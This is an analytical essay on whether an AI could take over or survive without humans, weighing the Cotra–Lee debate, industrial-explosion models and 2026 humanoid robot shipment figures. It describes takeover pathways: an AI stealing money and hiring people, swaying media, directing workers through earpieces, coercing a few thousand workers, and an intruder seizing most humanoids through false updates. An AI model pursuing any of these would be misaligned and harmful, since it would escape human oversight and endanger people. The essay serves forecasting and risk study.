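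Rotterdam is good evidence that a ruler doesn't need to kill many people, but it does little to show that a ruler can do without bodies. The Dutch gave in to an army that was already in the country and could bomb the next city, and the occupation then relied on soldiers in the streets and Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs. A bodiless AI would have to find substitutes for both the soldiers and the officials. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money and hire people, or flood the media with stories until nobody resisted. Neither idea is absurd, but the reply doesn't estimate how many people it would take to control a country.

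A commenter under the reply pointed out that RAND had chosen to study extinction and never claimed that anything less was harmless. The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest, since RAND's finding that killing everyone would be very hard and the Observatory's view that taking charge might be much easier could both be right.

### What AIs would need to survive alone

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient only if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

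At first the AIs might grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those gains would run out, and robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuits using light), and build data centers to hold the chips and power stations to run them. Meanwhile, the existing equipment would be wearing out. The AIs would also have to prepare for rare disasters, such as magnetic storms that can damage power grids.

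In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra debated that question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. It is the most useful discussion of the practical side. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like someone to count those people across the whole production chain and track how the number changes.

Lee's best example is the unwritten knowledge of semiconductor workers. If they all vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know something particular, such as which settings keep a certain machine from malfunctioning. An AI that had read every textbook would be in the same position. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge because doing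 so would be profitable, and that a generally capable AI could do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her answer seems sound for the chip factories, where there is a lot of money to be made, but less convincing for their many small suppliers, which nobody is in a hurry to automate.

Lee also stresses that the remaining human jobs would be scattered. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the other 1%. He thinks the remaining work in mines and forests, on telephone poles and in crawl spaces under buildings would together require far more than thousands of people.

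Machines might direct people long before they could replace them. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the big decisions and humans wear cameras and earpieces that tell them what to do, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He hopes nobody would put up with it. This resembles the echoborg experiments, but with workers instead of actors. The AI would hold power without being self-sufficient, so it would be vulnerable if people refused to work.

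That weapon gets weaker as the number of necessary people falls. An AI can't secretly bribe or threaten tens of millions of people. Cotra says that once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. The decline in that number therefore matters more for preventing a takeover than the date it reaches zero.

### How fast could machines multiply?

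How long AIs would need people depends partly on how quickly machines could build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes one way this could happen. In their account, AIs first direct human workers, much as Luna runs a shop in San Francisco, but give them expert advice on every task. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot-run factories build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

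Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used government statistics to estimate how fast an economy of robot factories could grow. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) draws on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machinery an aluminium smelter needs for each tonne it produces. Using 2017 figures for 402 American industries, Binder calculated that the whole system would double in size about once a year if machines did all the labour and nearly all the output went into expansion. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years.

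No economy has grown nearly this fast, because there is no point in building factories that nobody can staff. People today therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In an invented example, factories worth 100 make goods worth 100 in a year. If people consume 80 and repairs take 10, the factories grow by 10%. If nobody consumes anything, they grow by 90%. Once factories can also make workers, there is a reason to put everything left after repairs into building more factories.

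In Binder's model, if an AI that could do all human cognitive work appeared today, total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. Robots, machine tools and builders would be scarce at first, and prices of physical goods would rise. He thinks cheap oil would run out, but he doesn't think minerals would stop the growth. Switching to solar and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

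Going from 100,000 robots to a billion is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings. That would take a little over 13 years at one doubling a year, under seven years at two a year, and nearly 27 years at one every two years. The starting number matters much less than the doubling rate, since starting with a million robots would reduce the number of doublings by only 3.3.

Wear slows this down. If half the robots broke beyond repair each year, factories would have to build 150 new robots, instead of 100, to double a fleet of 100 in a year.

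Some jobs might be impossible to automate. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do them. If people had to handle one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This works in principle, but spare workers have to be in the right place and know the job, as Lee's miner in Chile shows. Even if Binder is right, an economy could grow twentyfold and still not be self-sufficient, because it would stop if the people doing those tasks disappeared.

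His strongest argument is that a crude hand can do skilled work if the mind controlling it is good enough. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch. These examples don't settle the question of cost. A nuclear plant can accept a manipulator that is expensive and needs constant attention, because the alternative is to expose a worker to radiation.

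Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At 40 hours a week, it would take about 25 weeks, not counting repairs and electricity. That would still be a bargain if the robot could do the job.

### The robots that exist now

Makers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they shipped more than 38,000, including over 16,000 between July and September, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Even if production stopped growing, the world would have made about 100,000 humanoids by the middle of 2027, so the starting point in the example above is close to reality.

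Growth is also faster than in the example, for now. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, or 1.6 doublings in a year. Earlier forecasts were too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of around 28,000 in 2026, and Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids.

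Longer-term forecasts assume slower growth. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which is a doubling every 16 months. Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million in the early 2030s.

All these numbers are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives a world total of about 19,100 humanoid robots, and Counterpoint Research gives more than 22,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's figure of over 40,000 for China alone. These groups probably define "humanoid" differently, and a committee that promotes the industry has some reason to count generously.

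The robots' uses matter more than their number. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" may well include robots rented to dance at events. Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that manufacturers have shown they can build humanoids in quantity and now have to show that the machines work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

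Ordinary factory robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted five million in use in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. At that rate, factories install about 75 conventional robots for each humanoid that goes to a factory or warehouse. Most conventional robots are arms fixed in one place, so they would be little use to an AI that had to repair a power line. The number of conventional robots in use grew by 9% in the year. At that pace, it would double every eight years and reach a billion in about 60 years.

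People in factories, paid by investors and customers, still build nearly all of these robots, and production would stop growing if the customers lost interest. This is not yet the industrial explosion that Binder and Forethought describe, in which robots build the robots.

But a hostile AI might benefit from the present boom without causing it. A RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It adds that the usual security practices for such machines could reduce the danger if their makers follow them. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint Research's count. An intruder who could send false updates from both companies could reach most of the world's humanoids, but defenders would also have few companies to secure.

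### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks AIs will more likely than not be able to do without people within ten years, and in January she wrote that it might happen within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Both expect AI to become much more capable, but they disagree about what very capable minds could do about the physical obstacles. Lee bases his view on machines he has reported on. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, probably because they need repairs and human helpers and earn little profit. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly for years before they were good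 enough to use without a driver. Lee expects humanoid robots to take another 10 to 20 years to become practical after the first prototype that can do everything a person can, because a robot whose elbow wears out in a week isn't useful.

Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, better AI would make many existing robots useful at once. The 2026 tests partly support her: some apparent clumsiness came from models that didn't know how to hold a pot, though fitting tight parts remained difficult. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might instead design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and so not need humanoids. Lee thinks such machines might take decades to develop.

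In another post, on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why her forecast timeline is so short. She asks what would happen to an industry's output if all its people left. In farming today it would fall to nothing, however many tractors remained. She calls it "adequacy" when machines could barely keep the industry running by themselves, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they now do in computer chess. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills quickly, after which the remaining work would mainly be deploying them widely enough and building enough robots.

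The forecast's later dates depend on its first steps, so they would also slip if AI research stalled short of parity. If it reaches parity, Lee's lunch robots become a less reliable guide, because human engineers had to solve all of their problems, while the next generation of robots might have millions of AI engineers. His point about repair would still hold, since testing how long a robot's elbow lasts takes time no matter how many engineers there are.

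Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, as would falling costs and easier repairs. He says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might be enough if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. The number of humanoids shipped in 2026 is evidence for Cotra's view. Lee's case is strongest on repairs, though there is little public evidence either way. A ten-year forecast has to cover mines and telephone poles as well as chip factories, so ten years still looks too soon.

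### Do robot stories mislead the public?

If people can do an AI's physical work for years, stories and pictures that present the danger as a robot may draw attention to the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute complains that newspapers illustrate warnings about AI with armed, red-eyed robots. It says these articles describe a scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. In its view, the real concern is a very capable machine with the wrong goals, and the articles confuse this with consciousness, evil and robots.

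The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argued more broadly in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) that popular stories tend to give AI a human-like body and to swing between extreme hopes and extreme fears, which can distort public debate about existing AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, Cambridge researchers who contributed to that work, have since made similar arguments.

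There is some evidence that people confuse AI with robots. Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed a representative sample of the British public for *Scary Robots* (2019). When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% thought it meant robots. The survey doesn't show that films caused this. News pictures, toys and advertisements for robot vacuum cleaners could have the same effect, and people who already think of AI as robots may be more likely to remember robot films. More than a billion people have also used AI as text on a screen since ChatGPT came out, after the survey, so the share who think it means robots has probably fallen.

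Someone with a mistaken definition may still judge the risk correctly. A better test would show one group a story about an AI with a robot body and another group the same story with an AI that hires people, then ask both groups to rate the danger from a program with a bank account and no robot.
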